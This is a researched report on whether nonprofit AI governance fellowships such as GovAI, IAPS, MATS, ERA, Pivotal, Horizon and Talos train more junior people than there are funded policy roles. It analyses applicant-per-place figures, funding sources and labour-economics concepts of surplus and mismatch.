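# Oversupply of junior AI governance trainees relative to available policy roles

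## The training programmes and the jobs they lead to

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use advanced AI. This report covers the part that deals with severe risks, such as an AI system helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A handful of nonprofit programmes train newcomers for this work. Many more people apply than the programmes can admit, and jobs for beginners seem scarce, so some people worry that the field trains more people than it can employ. Judging that worry requires knowing what the jobs are, how people usually reach them, and who runs and pays for the training.

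### What the work consists of

Some government jobs involve working out how to restrict exports of AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance. *Technical governance*, a guide by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how within months Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification changed just enough to fall under the limit. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers these rules, have to work out which property of a chip to regulate so that the next redesign doesn't evade the limit too. Congressional staff also work on such problems. Committee staff do more of the writing of bills than members' personal staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*.

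Think tanks mostly produce analysis that officials can use. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a typical case, in which Amelia Michael, a researcher at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI, in London), compared the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, where American cloud companies were considering building. She found that total costs were about the same. If that is right, the companies have some reason other than cost for considering the Emirates, perhaps subsidies or a wish to hedge against delays at home. The estimate is provisional because nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the Emirates. Work like this can take years to attract policymakers' interest. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* recounts that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank,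 began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and that its researchers later testified to Congress on the subject.

Governance staff at an AI company write and apply its safety framework, which sets thresholds beyond which a model would pose an unacceptable risk and describes the measures the company will take to stay below them. These staff face the awkward question of whether the company may relax its safeguards once a competitor has released an equally risky model. Some companies' policies allow this, and GovAI researchers have raised concerns about the practice. Companies now also have to make their frameworks consistent with new legal requirements in California, New York and the European Union.

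Among evaluation bodies, the independent evaluator METR checks whether a model has dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Officials can't judge how worried to be from a test score alone, so some people in the field estimate the risk it implies. Luca Righetti of GovAI considered a case in which AI helps science and engineering graduates plan an attack and raises the share of them able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Reviewers reached similar middle estimates, with wide uncertainty.

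In job adverts, "AI governance" can also mean corporate compliance, which is closely related to privacy and audit work. A bank that screens loan applications with AI, for example, needs someone to keep a list of its AI systems, check them for unlawful discrimination and prepare the paperwork for regulators. This job market is the larger one, since almost any big firm may need such a person and only a few companies build the most advanced models. Compliance overlaps a little with work on severe risks, because auditors who check whether an AI developer follows the rules do something similar. 80,000 Hours expects the number of these auditors to grow as more regulation takes effect. Even so, a count of every advert with "AI governance" in the title would be a very poor guide to the prospects of someone who trained to work on severe risks.

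### From course to job

Newcomers usually begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit, runs one that takes six days full time, or longer part time. GovAI has a twelve-week part-time version with seminars and workshops. The next step is a fellowship, typically about three months of supervised work on one project, with a stipend. Some fellows then move to a temporary research post of six months to a year, which gives them time to publish and meet possible employers. The final step is a long-term role, such as analyst at a think tank, adviser in a government department or member of a company's policy team. One advert on the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* offered $120,000 to $200,000 for a "technical governance researcher" to analyse AI policies, standards and proposals.

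Titles easily mislead outsiders. At GovAI, a Seasonal Fellow is a trainee for three months, a Research Scholar has a one-year visiting position, and a Research Fellow has a more permanent job.

Claire Dennis took nearly the whole route. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes how Dennis finished a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton, joined the ERA fellowship in Cambridge in 2023 and co-wrote a report there on what the United Nations could do about AI. Dennis then became a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA chose this example for prospective applicants, so it illustrates the route but doesn't show how often people complete it.

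Many people skip stages or repeat them. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes Yvette Bourcicot among its former fellows. She arrived after more than two decades in national security and technology policy and had been a senior civilian official of the US Army. Another former fellow, Severin Field, had worked as an engineer at Intel and had already completed a different fellowship, MATS. Other routes bypass the fellowships. In Congress, a common path starts on the personal staff of a member who is active on AI and later leads to a committee job, and 80,000 Hours also mentions policy master's degrees and election campaigns.

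### The main programmes

Five of the best-known programmes are short fellowships built around a project.

In GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, Seasonal Fellows spend two weeks surveying the field, choose a question with a supervisor, and write up the answer as anything from a journal article to an op-ed. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* replaces the research with practical work, such as organising events or writing policy memos, and outside bodies including the UK's AI Security Institute have proposed projects for it. The London office can sponsor visas, but GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open only to people who already have the right to work in the United States.

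IAPS brings all its fellows to Washington for two weeks, then pairs each with a mentor for ten more weeks. Fellows choose between a research and an applied track, and may draft briefings, review bills or help run workshops.

MATS began as a programme in technical AI safety, the attempt to make AI systems themselves behave as intended. It now has seven tracks, including one for governance. According to MATS's *Policy and Governance*, fellows on that track study subjects such as data centre inspections and export controls, and finish with a concrete product such as a policy memo or a comment on a proposed regulation.

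ERA, in Cambridge, has a technical stream, a governance stream and a third in between, which ERA's *About the Fellowship* calls "technical AI governance". Fellows in this third stream might study how a regulator could verify a developer's claims about the computing power used for a model.

At Pivotal, in London, each fellow meets weekly with an outside mentor and with a research manager. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) write in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* that fellows usually produce a paper or a policy brief.

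MATS, ERA and Pivotal train technical researchers as well as governance people, so their trainee totals include many who never meant to work in policy.

| Programme and intake | Length | Pay | Possible continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, London, winter 2027 | 3 months | £12,000 | Separate one-year Research Scholar posts |
| GovAI, Washington, winter 2027 | 3 months | $21,000 | Separate one-year Research Scholar posts |
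| IAPS, spring 2027 | 3 months | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Extension on application; 4 to 12 weeks in the previous cohort |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000 | 6 months or more as a Research Scholar |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Up to 6 months |

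Horizon and Talos work differently, because they put people inside a host organisation.

The Horizon Fellowship covers AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Its fellows train remotely and part time from January to March, then look for a host in April and May with introductions from Horizon. They usually start full-time work in the summer at a federal agency, a congressional office or a Washington think tank. Horizon pays them and the host directs their work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, get six months and can go only to think tanks. Fellows and senior fellows get a year, with a possible second term.

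Talos runs a similar programme in Europe, which starts with an eight-week reading group with guest speakers and a week of meetings in Brussels. The strongest fellows then get a paid placement of about six months in a think tank, government or international organisation. Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements* puts the cost of a junior placement at €20,000. CFG, one of the hosts, confirms in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that Talos covers this cost.

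Horizon and Talos supply staff whom the host does not have to pay. A placement shows that the host wants the help, but is weaker evidence that the host has money for a job afterwards.

The fellows pay no fees, and most of the programmes' money comes from philanthropy, much of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving helps fund GovAI and has supplied most of Talos's budget so far. Under its old name it granted £686,000 for Pivotal's fellowships, about £1.9 million for ERA's fellowships and a conference, and $2.3 million for research projects in one MATS cohort. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Coefficient Giving supported Talos, is also Horizon's largest donor in US tax filings. It gave $11.8 million of the $30.1 million that Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts for 2022 to 2024. 80,000 Hours, whose guides direct readers to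 several of these programmes, also names Coefficient Giving as its main funder.

Open Philanthropy, which also funds training, pays for some of the work that graduates hope to do. For instance, it gave the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 for AI governance papers and briefings. Its decisions can therefore affect both training and jobs, which different people pay for in most occupations.

### Why the field grew after 2023

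Most of these programmes predate the boom. GovAI began at Yale in 2016, and Horizon, Talos and ERA all existed by the end of 2022.

80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* links the growing interest in regulating AI to the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot a few months later. It adds that talk of catastrophic risk became more prominent at the same time. In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, the first major meeting of governments about the most advanced AI. Governments issued a joint declaration there, and the UK announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The United States set up its own institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the European Commission's new AI Office needed people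 who could apply the Act to the companies that build the largest models.

These offices affected hiring directly because they were new employers with posts to fill. They affected training through the funders and programmes, which had to guess how many people the new institutions would hire. In a fundraising appeal, Talos Network argues that Europe needs capable people to draft and enforce its AI laws, and that donors should therefore pay to train them. The appeal doesn't establish how many posts there would be.

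### Applicants, trainees and roles

An applicant is anyone who applies to a training programme, qualified or not. Someone who applies to GovAI, IAPS and Pivotal in the same year appears in all three programmes' figures. A trainee is anyone with a place on a fellowship or similar programme, and becomes a graduate on finishing it. A trainee can also appear in two programmes' figures, as Field did at MATS and IAPS.

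A governance role is a job that lasts beyond a fellowship, focuses mainly on AI governance or evaluating AI systems, and is in government, a think tank, an AI company, an evaluation body or an advocacy group. It is entry-level if it is open to someone with about two years' experience or less.

Some posts fall between training and employment. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office may do the same work as a regular staffer, but is still a trainee because Horizon pays the salary and the term is limited. One-year research posts are harder to classify. They last longer than a fellowship and pay for real work, but their holders will soon be looking for a job again. GovAI separates temporary roles from longer-term ones when it reports on its alumni. Counting the one-year posts as jobs makes the number of available roles look larger.

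## What would count as an oversupply

Labour economists say a job market has a surplus when people offer more work than employers want to buy at the going wage, and a shortage when the reverse is true. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *Occupational Labor Shortages*, count an imbalance as a shortage only if it lasts, and only for a particular place and time. Both conditions make sense for a surplus too.

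AI governance has a surplus of junior trainees if, for several years in a row, there are more graduates able to do entry-level governance work and willing to accept the terms offered than there are funded entry-level roles. The surplus is an oversupply if its main cause is the number of people trained. Graduates who return to a law firm by choice aren't part of the surplus, nor are those whom no employer would consider good enough. A few months of job searching after a fellowship isn't evidence of a surplus, because even a healthy job market has some job seekers and some vacancies.

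### An invented example

Suppose five programmes have 40 places each, and the same 1,000 people apply to all five. Each programme accurately reports 25 applicants per place, but the field as a whole has 1,000 people for 200 places, or 5 per place. The programmes' figure is five times higher because all five count the same people.

Suppose all 200 trainees finish and employers have 150 governance roles open that year. That makes 1.3 graduates per role. If employers will hire newcomers for only half of those roles, there are 2.7 graduates for each of the 75 roles they can apply for. The second ratio is the better guide to a beginner's chances.

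Changing one assumption at a time shows how loosely competition for places and competition for jobs are connected.

| Invented case | Reported applicants per place | People per place | Graduates per role | Graduates per role open to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25 | 5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Each person applies to only one programme | 5 | 5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Twice as many people apply | 50 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
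| Programmes double their places | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Doubling the places makes it easier to get into training and harder to get a job afterwards.

The number of people looking for roles can also grow while the ratio of new graduates to roles stays the same. If 200 people graduate and 150 roles open to newcomers each year, 50 people miss out in the first year. If everyone who misses out keeps looking, 250 people compete for 150 roles in the second year and 300 in the third, although there are still about 1.3 new graduates per role.

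On the other hand, a ratio above one doesn't prove that anyone is stuck, because some graduates may not want these roles. The same problem arose with doctorates. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many Ph.D. Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, calculated that an American engineering professor trains an average of 7.8 new PhDs over a career. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of them can replace the professor, so just 12.8% of graduates can get academic positions. A writer in *Discover* objected that this assumes every PhD wants to be a professor, and that nobody can say how excessive the number is without knowing how many don't. In the invented example, if 50 of the 200 graduates always meant to do a doctorate or return to an old employer, the other 150 match the 150 roles exactly.

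### What people confuse with oversupply

A fellowship's selectivity is not evidence of oversupply. In the example, every programme rejects 96% of its applicants, and would do so whether employers had 50 roles or 500.

Mismatch means that posts stay open while trained people lack work, because the people don't fit the posts in skill, seniority, place or nationality. Barnow and colleagues note that one part of an occupation can have a shortage while another has a surplus, if the workers can't stand in for each other. For example, US statistics put all computer programmers in one occupation, although an employer who needs one programming language can't use somebody who only knows another. AI governance could likewise look balanced overall despite a mismatch. If 150 graduates faced 150 roles, but 75 of the roles needed ten years in government, the overall ratio would be 1.0, yet half the graduates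 would be left without a role, and training fewer beginners wouldn't fill the 75 senior posts.

A lack of money to hire is harder to tell apart from oversupply, because both leave more graduates than funded roles. The difference is whether employers would hire more graduates if they received a grant. Suppose a think tank has useful work for two more analysts and a manager with time to supervise them, but no money to pay them. A grant would let it hire two unplaced graduates, so it would be odd to say that the field had trained two people too many.

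The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron addressed a similar confusion in 1959, when people were complaining that the United States had too few scientists and engineers to stay prosperous and militarily strong. Arrow and Capron wrote that the complaint concerned what was "really a shortage of demand", because the people making it thought employers should want more engineers than they did. Barnow and colleagues, who quote the passage, call this a social demand shortage. People who say the world needs more people in AI governance are often making this kind of claim, which can be true even while graduates can't find jobs. The claim is also hard to check. In 1988 a US government commission on nursing refused to define a nurse shortage by clinical need because it found no objective way to measure the shortfall, and measuring how many AI policy analysts a country needs would be no easier.

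### Why pay doesn't settle the question

In an ordinary market, pay is a useful clue because it tends to rise when trained people are scarce and to stagnate or fall when they are plentiful. In a 1950s study, David Blank and George Stigler used trends in relative wages and found no significant shortage of American engineers. But Köllő, Nagy and Tóth note that Blank and Stigler relied on wages only after checking that nobody was fixing them and that engineers could move freely enough for supply to respond.

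AI governance would fail that check. The European Commission pays AI Office staff on rigid scales. *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a Transformer article from autumn 2025, reported that recent adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000 and that the office still had no head for its safety unit. Britain's AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service rates. These differences come from how each government set up its office, so neither pay level is much of a guide to how many suitable people there are.

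Donors influence pay in much of the nonprofit sector through stipends and the size of their grants. A fellowship with far more applicants than places doesn't have to lower its stipend to bring the two into balance. A commenter on the forum post *Offering higher salaries than social sector peers* noted that many of the high payers around effective altruism are funders, which can afford salaries that the groups they fund can't. A high salary may therefore reflect the employer's budget more than a shortage of workers.

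Low pay can produce a surplus of beginners and a shortage of experienced candidates at the same time. Before the boom in AI governance, Jon Behar argued in *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* that low salaries at effective altruist organisations put off experienced candidates more than beginners. Experienced people usually have better-paid alternatives, and more of them have mortgages and children. Beginners give up less, and may value the status and sense of mission more. Behar would call an organisation short of talent only if it offers competitive pay and still can't easily hire the people it needs. By that test, an empty senior post at a think tank that pays badly isn't evidence that talent is scarce.

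How employers recruit may be a better sign of oversupply than what they pay, but it isn't reliable either. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, expect employers in a real shortage to advertise more widely, lower their minimum requirements or train people themselves. Employers with plenty of candidates might do the reverse and raise their requirements. But the same article describes how American pharmacists began requiring a doctorate, and physical therapists were moving the same way, although both job markets had long been tight.

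### The oversupply argument in four premises

The case that the field trains too many beginners, and that this matters, can be set out as follows:

1. Far more suitable people want to enter than training can take.
2. Training produces more graduates than there are roles open to them.
3. The gap comes from too much training, not from limits on hiring or from mismatch.
4. Those left without roles are lost to the field or harmed.

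The queue to enter training can keep a surplus going. In most occupations, bad job prospects discourage newcomers and the surplus shrinks. In the invented example, though, four out of five applicants could give up and the programmes could still fill all 200 places. This assumes that programmes have plenty of suitable applicants, and the evidence so far is mixed. In 2023 a GovAI representative wrote in the forum discussion *AI strategy career pipeline* that its summer fellowship accepted roughly 5% of applicants and had to reject people who seemed "really promising". But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, reports that at least a few governance fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, and suggests they may have had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements. Both could be true if the best-known programmes get most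 of the strong candidates.

Finding about as many suitable, funded roles as graduates for several years in a row would refute the claim that graduates outnumber the roles open to them. Counting roles is hard because some advertised jobs don't exist yet. *Are there enough opportunities for AI safety specialists?* (2023) reviewed 80,000 Hours' job board that May. Of the 72 research and engineering listings in AI safety, 6 were only invitations to express interest, and 9 of the 40 operations listings were general applications with no apparent opening.

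The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites expressions of interest in about 40 posts during 2027, but the EU has yet to agree the budget, and the Commission may postpone or stop recruitment. Only EU citizens can apply, and the legal officer posts require at least two years' experience in areas such as EU digital or competition law. A graduate may therefore be eligible for all of the posts or none of them. A fair count of openings would leave out unfunded posts and treat nationalities and levels of experience separately. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found almost no public information about governance organisations' hiring needs, so outsiders can't make that count with any confidence.

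A ratio of trainees to roles cannot establish that training caused the gap. Funded posts that stay empty while graduates look for work would point to mismatch. A burst of junior hiring soon after employers received new grants would point to lack of money. If employers had money and still hired no more beginners, the reason might be absorption capacity, meaning the number of newcomers that existing organisations can supervise and pay. Over one year, a lack of supervisors affects job seekers in the same way as an excess of trainees, but over five years organisations can promote or recruit more managers. Saying that the field trains too many people is therefore partly a judgment that it would be wiser to train fewer than to build the capacity to hire them.

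The last premise depends on what happens to trainees who don't get governance roles. If most of them took jobs in ordinary technology policy, used what they had learned and moved into governance when posts came up, even a large surplus might do little damage. If most left for good, that wouldn't prove that the shortage of roles drove them away, because some would have left anyway. Researchers would need to know how many had wanted to stay and had looked for work. Harm to the trainees themselves needs separate evidence. Behar quotes a graduate of a leading university who made more than 20 unsuccessful job applications in seven months and whose depression and anxiety got worse. This shows that such harm happens, but not how common it is.

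### Hard cases

A Horizon placement counts as training because Horizon pays the salary for a limited term. Binghamton University reports that nearly all of Horizon's fellows find a host, but that doesn't show how many people the hosts would hire at the going wage.

Whether the money stays with the post or goes with the person matters more than whether it is philanthropic, because donors also pay for many ordinary think tank jobs. When an analyst leaves a donor-funded think tank, the think tank can usually advertise the job, but when a Horizon fellow leaves, Horizon's payments stop. If 30 of the 150 roles in the invented example were placements like Horizon's, 120 lasting roles would remain. People finishing those placements would still need jobs, so over time 200 graduates a year would compete for 120 roles, and the ratio of graduates to roles would rise from 1.3 to 1.7.

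A graduate who takes a second fellowship appears twice in the programmes' totals. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine technical and governance programmes and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Counting each person once, at the end of their last fellowship, removes the duplicates. If 20 of the 200 graduates go straight into more training, 180 compete for the 150 roles that year, and the ratio falls to 1.2. The lower ratio may hide a surplus, though, if some of those 20 returned to training because they couldn't find a job, rather than turning one down to learn more. A list of past fellowships doesn't show which happened.

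Some trainees already have a job to return to. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* was open to established professionals new to AI governance as well as to people early in their careers. Outside AI, Georgetown University's *Capitol Hill Fellowship* places federal employees on congressional staff for 7 or 12 months. A trade official might spend three months studying chip exports and then return to the same job. The ratio of graduates to open roles should exclude both the official, who never competes for a role, and the job, which nobody else could have applied for. If the official still works mainly on other kinds of trade, a programme that counts only governance jobs would record a failure, even if the official now notices when a company has redesigned a chip to stay under an export limit, which may be what the programme's donors wanted.

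## How many people apply for each training place

The oversupply argument starts from the claim that far more suitable people want training than programmes can take. Programmes publish plenty about how many people apply, but little about how many applicants are suitable.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the number of applicants for its Seasonal Fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024. In 2025, GovAI received 18,000 applications.

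| Year | Applications | Fellows | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | about 24 | 28 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 269 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 222 |

GovAI said its 36 fellows in 2024 were a 50% increase, which implies about 24 in 2023. For 2025 it reports 81 fellows in the chapter on training but 74 in the director's introduction. Using 74 would raise the 2025 ratio to 243 applications per place. Either way, competition eased a little that year, because places more than doubled while applications rose by 86%.

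Growth in 2025 looks even slower per cohort. GovAI ran two cohorts in 2024 and three in 2025, including its first in Washington, so average applications per cohort rose by about a quarter, from 4,850 to 6,000. These figures are rough because GovAI doesn't specify whether a year's total includes applications for a cohort that starts the following January.

Other programmes also reject nearly all applicants. According to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants in 2025, which is at least 193 applicants per place. Horizon reported in its review of 2025 that applications to its existing programmes more than tripled that year, but this growth rate doesn't show how many people compete for each place. Häberli and colleagues put Pivotal's usual acceptance rate higher than IAPS's, at around 3%, or about 33 applicants per place.

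Technical safety programs can also have many applicants per place. Anthropic's fellowship for technical safety researchers took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*. That is over 60 applicants per place, more than at Pivotal but far fewer than at GovAI.

### Admissions at MATS

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, for a summer 2026 intake that covered both technical and governance work. Applicants filled in a general form and ticked the tracks that interested them. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and a round of language-model scoring cut the numbers again. The remaining applicants applied to particular mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. The top-ranked applicants got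 offers, and the other ranked applicants went on a waiting list.

| Track ticked | Applied | Passed first screen | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offered a place | Applicants per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 402 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 26 |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 341 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 19 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 1,592 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 16 |
| Theory | 687 | 600 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 19 |
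| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 214 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 46 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 1,991 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 17 |

The rows overlap because people could tick several tracks. They add up to 3,465 choices by 2,203 people, or about 1.6 each. The offers overlap too. Seventeen people who had ticked Policy and Strategy got a place at MATS, but some may have joined an Empirical project, running experiments on AI models, so MATS may have offered fewer than 17 places in policy.

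The table allows a rough check on how applicants with no interest in Empirical work fared. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had ticked Empirical. The other 19 came from the 520 applicants who hadn't, which is about 27 applicants per offer, compared with 16 among those who had. Anyone interested only in governance is in the group with the lower offer rate, along with some of the theorists and computing specialists.

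Governance applicants were more likely than Empirical applicants to pass the central review, but less likely to be ranked by mentors. Half of the Policy and Strategy applicants who passed the first screen went on to the mentors, compared with 40% of the Empirical ones. Mentors then ranked 15% of those Policy and Strategy applicants and 23% of the Empirical ones. MATS may have had too few governance mentors for the number of applicants who passed the review, or those mentors may have been more selective, but the table doesn't show which.

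These figures come from a website with no named author, and its commentary sometimes contradicts its tables. For example, according to the commentary, Theory and Compute Infrastructure applicants had higher pass rates than Empirical applicants at most stages, but the tables show both groups getting offers at lower rates. The tables are the better guide, and they fit MATS's *Summer 2026*, which gives a cohort of 120 fellows, close to the 126 offers, and confirms that applicants could choose as many tracks as they wished. *Summer 2026* doesn't break down applicants by track.

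MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) lists 1,454 completed applications for the cohort that corresponds to summer 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows. That is about 15 applicants per place. The ratio rose to 18 a year later, but it is still far lower than at GovAI or IAPS.

### What a count of applications measures

The number of applicants per place varies this much even between programmes that train similar people, so it may not mainly reflect how many people want to enter the field. It also depends on how often each person applies, how long the form takes and where a programme advertises.

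The same person can be counted in many programmes' applicant totals. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes applying to seven AI safety programmes, including MATS and ERA. The applications took about 61 hours in total, from 3 hours for one programme to 22 for MATS. Most forms had similar questions, so yeedrag mostly reused answers written for MATS. Another programme, Astra, accepted the same coding test and references. yeedrag got three offers, accepted Astra's and turned down ERA's.

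yeedrag is a technical researcher, and governance applicants may apply less widely. But the figures for governance allow a rough estimate of how many people there are for each place in the whole field. Weronika Żurek, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy, and guessed that the number who finish them each year is in the mid-hundreds. Suppose there are 500 places. GovAI's 18,000 applications must have come from at least 6,000 people if they were spread over three cohorts and nobody applied to the same cohort twice. That gives at least 12 people per place. At the other extreme, suppose that all 18,000 were different people and that none of them applied to IAPS. The two programmes would then have attracted 23,600 people, or 47 for each of the 500 places.

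Counting people who applied to neither programme would raise both figures. Even so, the field as a whole is probably much easier to enter than GovAI's ratio of 222 suggests, though it has many more applicants than places.

Programmes have also made applying easier. MATS (2026) shortened its form for the summer cohort so that most people could finish in one to two hours, and encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet all its criteria. Completed applications rose by 71% from the previous cohort. The shorter form may have helped, but interest in AI was also growing, and nobody can tell from the totals how much each contributed. Pivotal cut its main form to under an hour in spring 2026, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. It also offered $1,000 for recommending someone it later accepted. AI writing tools presumably save applicants time too, although MATS forbids using them on the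 form without explicit permission.

Some applicants find these fellowships on websites that list funded opportunities of every kind. Opportunity Desk (2025) reposted Horizon's call for applications in July 2025, the year Horizon's applications tripled. PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a copy of the call on a job board, kept Horizon's advice that anyone excited by the programme but unsure of their qualifications should apply. fundsforNGOs (2026) advertised another Horizon programme, a part-time course for people at any career stage who want to work in AI policy. A reader of such sites might apply to a dozen unrelated schemes in a month. It is unclear how many applicants arrive this way, but each is counted in the totals just like someone who has spent two years preparing for AI governance.

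The applicants also aren't all beginners. GovAI noticed more mid- and late-career professionals among its applicants in 2024. Experienced applicants who fail to get a place, such as a trade lawyer, aren't part of an oversupply of juniors.

### How many applicants are suitable

*How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*, a 2026 forum post, sorts rejected applicants into four groups. Near misses would have been a good fit if there had been more places. Others need more training first. Long shots probably wouldn't fit even with training, and the rest applied to the wrong programme, as when a policy person applies for a technical fellowship. Only the near misses clearly support the claim that there are too few training places for suitable people. The post doesn't estimate the size of each group.

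Some programmes evidently do reject applicants who came close to getting a place. The post's author collected rejection letters from about 20 organisations and found that a few write separately to their strongest rejected applicants. Horizon invites the best applicants it rejects from its part-time course to a workshop in Washington, pays their expenses and puts them on lists of promising candidates, which suggests it considers them suitable.

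According to MATS's tables, only about 10% of applicants failed the first screen, so few were clearly unsuitable, although the minimum standard may have been low. Mentors invited 519 people to an interview or a work test, about four for each offer. They ranked 189, or 1.5 for each offer, and 63 of those ended up on the waiting list. Mentors ranked 30 people who had ticked Policy and Strategy, and 13 of them didn't get an offer.

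The ratio of 1.5 probably underestimates the number of suitable people per place, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank ten. The ratio of 17 applicants per offer is certainly too high. If the true number is around four, MATS turns away many capable people, but far fewer than its rejection rate suggests. The same proportions may not hold for GovAI, which has many more applicants per place and may attract a larger share who are unlikely to be suitable.

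Żurek reported that a few governance fellowships had left places empty, which is harder to reconcile with a large supply of suitable applicants. The finding came from research that was still unpublished when the review appeared, and Żurek didn't name the programmes or say how many places went unfilled. If the programmes were small or new, the finding would be little evidence about GovAI or IAPS. It would seriously weaken the claim that suitable people are plentiful if a well-known programme couldn't fill its places from thousands of applications.

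A programme can also end up with empty places if its reviewers miss good candidates, perhaps because they have so little time for each one. At ten minutes per application, reading 6,000 applications for one cohort would take 1,000 hours. GovAI's talent team had four members in 2025, so each would need more than six weeks of full-time work if they did all the reading themselves. Żurek adds that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so a programme can reject strong people without realising it.

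Places can also go unfilled when applicants' interests don't match those of the available mentors. A programme may have a supervisor for work on chip exports, but a strong applicant who wants to study European law. An applicant with several offers can also turn a programme down late, as yeedrag's experience shows, and by then its next choices may have gone elsewhere. In both cases, places can stay empty even though there are enough suitable people.

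The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that the best-known programmes turn away some people who could do the training, and have probably done so for several years. It is uncertain whether there are *far* more suitable people than places across the field, and a figure such as 222 applicants per place isn't enough to establish this.

### Why people apply when the odds are so poor

It may seem odd that thousands of people apply when nearly all of them will fail. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* uses a simple calculation to show that applying can still be reasonable. In outline, the expected value of an application is

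p × (stipend + other benefits − income given up) + £10 − (hours spent × value of an hour)

where *p* is the applicant's chance of getting in. The other benefits include contacts, a start in a new career and the good that the applicant expects to do. The £10 stands for what people learn from the process even if they fail.

Pivotal's first example is an undergraduate who values their time at £20 an hour and needs four hours to apply, a cost of £80. The stipend is £7,500, the student values the other benefits at £8,000, and accepting would mean giving up £3,000 from part-time work, so a place is worth £12,500 more than the alternative. The student guesses a 2% chance of success, which makes the expected value of that £12,500 equal to £250. Adding the £10 and subtracting the £80 leaves an expected gain of £180. With a 3.5% chance, the gain would be about £370.

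Applying would be worthwhile even without the large amount the student counted for other benefits. A place would then be worth only £4,500 more than the alternative, but with a 3.5% chance of getting one, applying would still leave the student almost £90 better off on average.

Pivotal's second example is a professional who values an hour at £60, would give up £16,000 in salary, and values the other benefits at £10,000. For this person, a place is worth £1,500 more than not taking it. Even with a 10% chance of success, a three-hour application has an expected loss of £20. Cutting the application to two hours turns that into an expected gain of £40, which helps explain why Pivotal shortened its form.

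The numbers are invented, and Pivotal published them while recruiting. The calculation also depends on the applicant's estimate of *p*, and the average acceptance rate can be a very misleading estimate. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 35 places, and the programme would seriously consider only 100 of them. Those 100 each have a 35% chance. The other 900 have almost none, and an undergraduate among them can expect to lose about £70 worth of time. But Pivotal admits that people find it hard to judge their own chances, and worries both that the 3.5% average puts off strong candidates and that others ignore it.

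An applicant can take only one full-time place at a time, so applying to each additional programme brings less benefit than the one before. It also takes less work if the answers can be reused. Each person who applies slightly lowers everyone else's chances and gives the reviewers more to read, but applicants don't consider these effects when deciding whether to apply.

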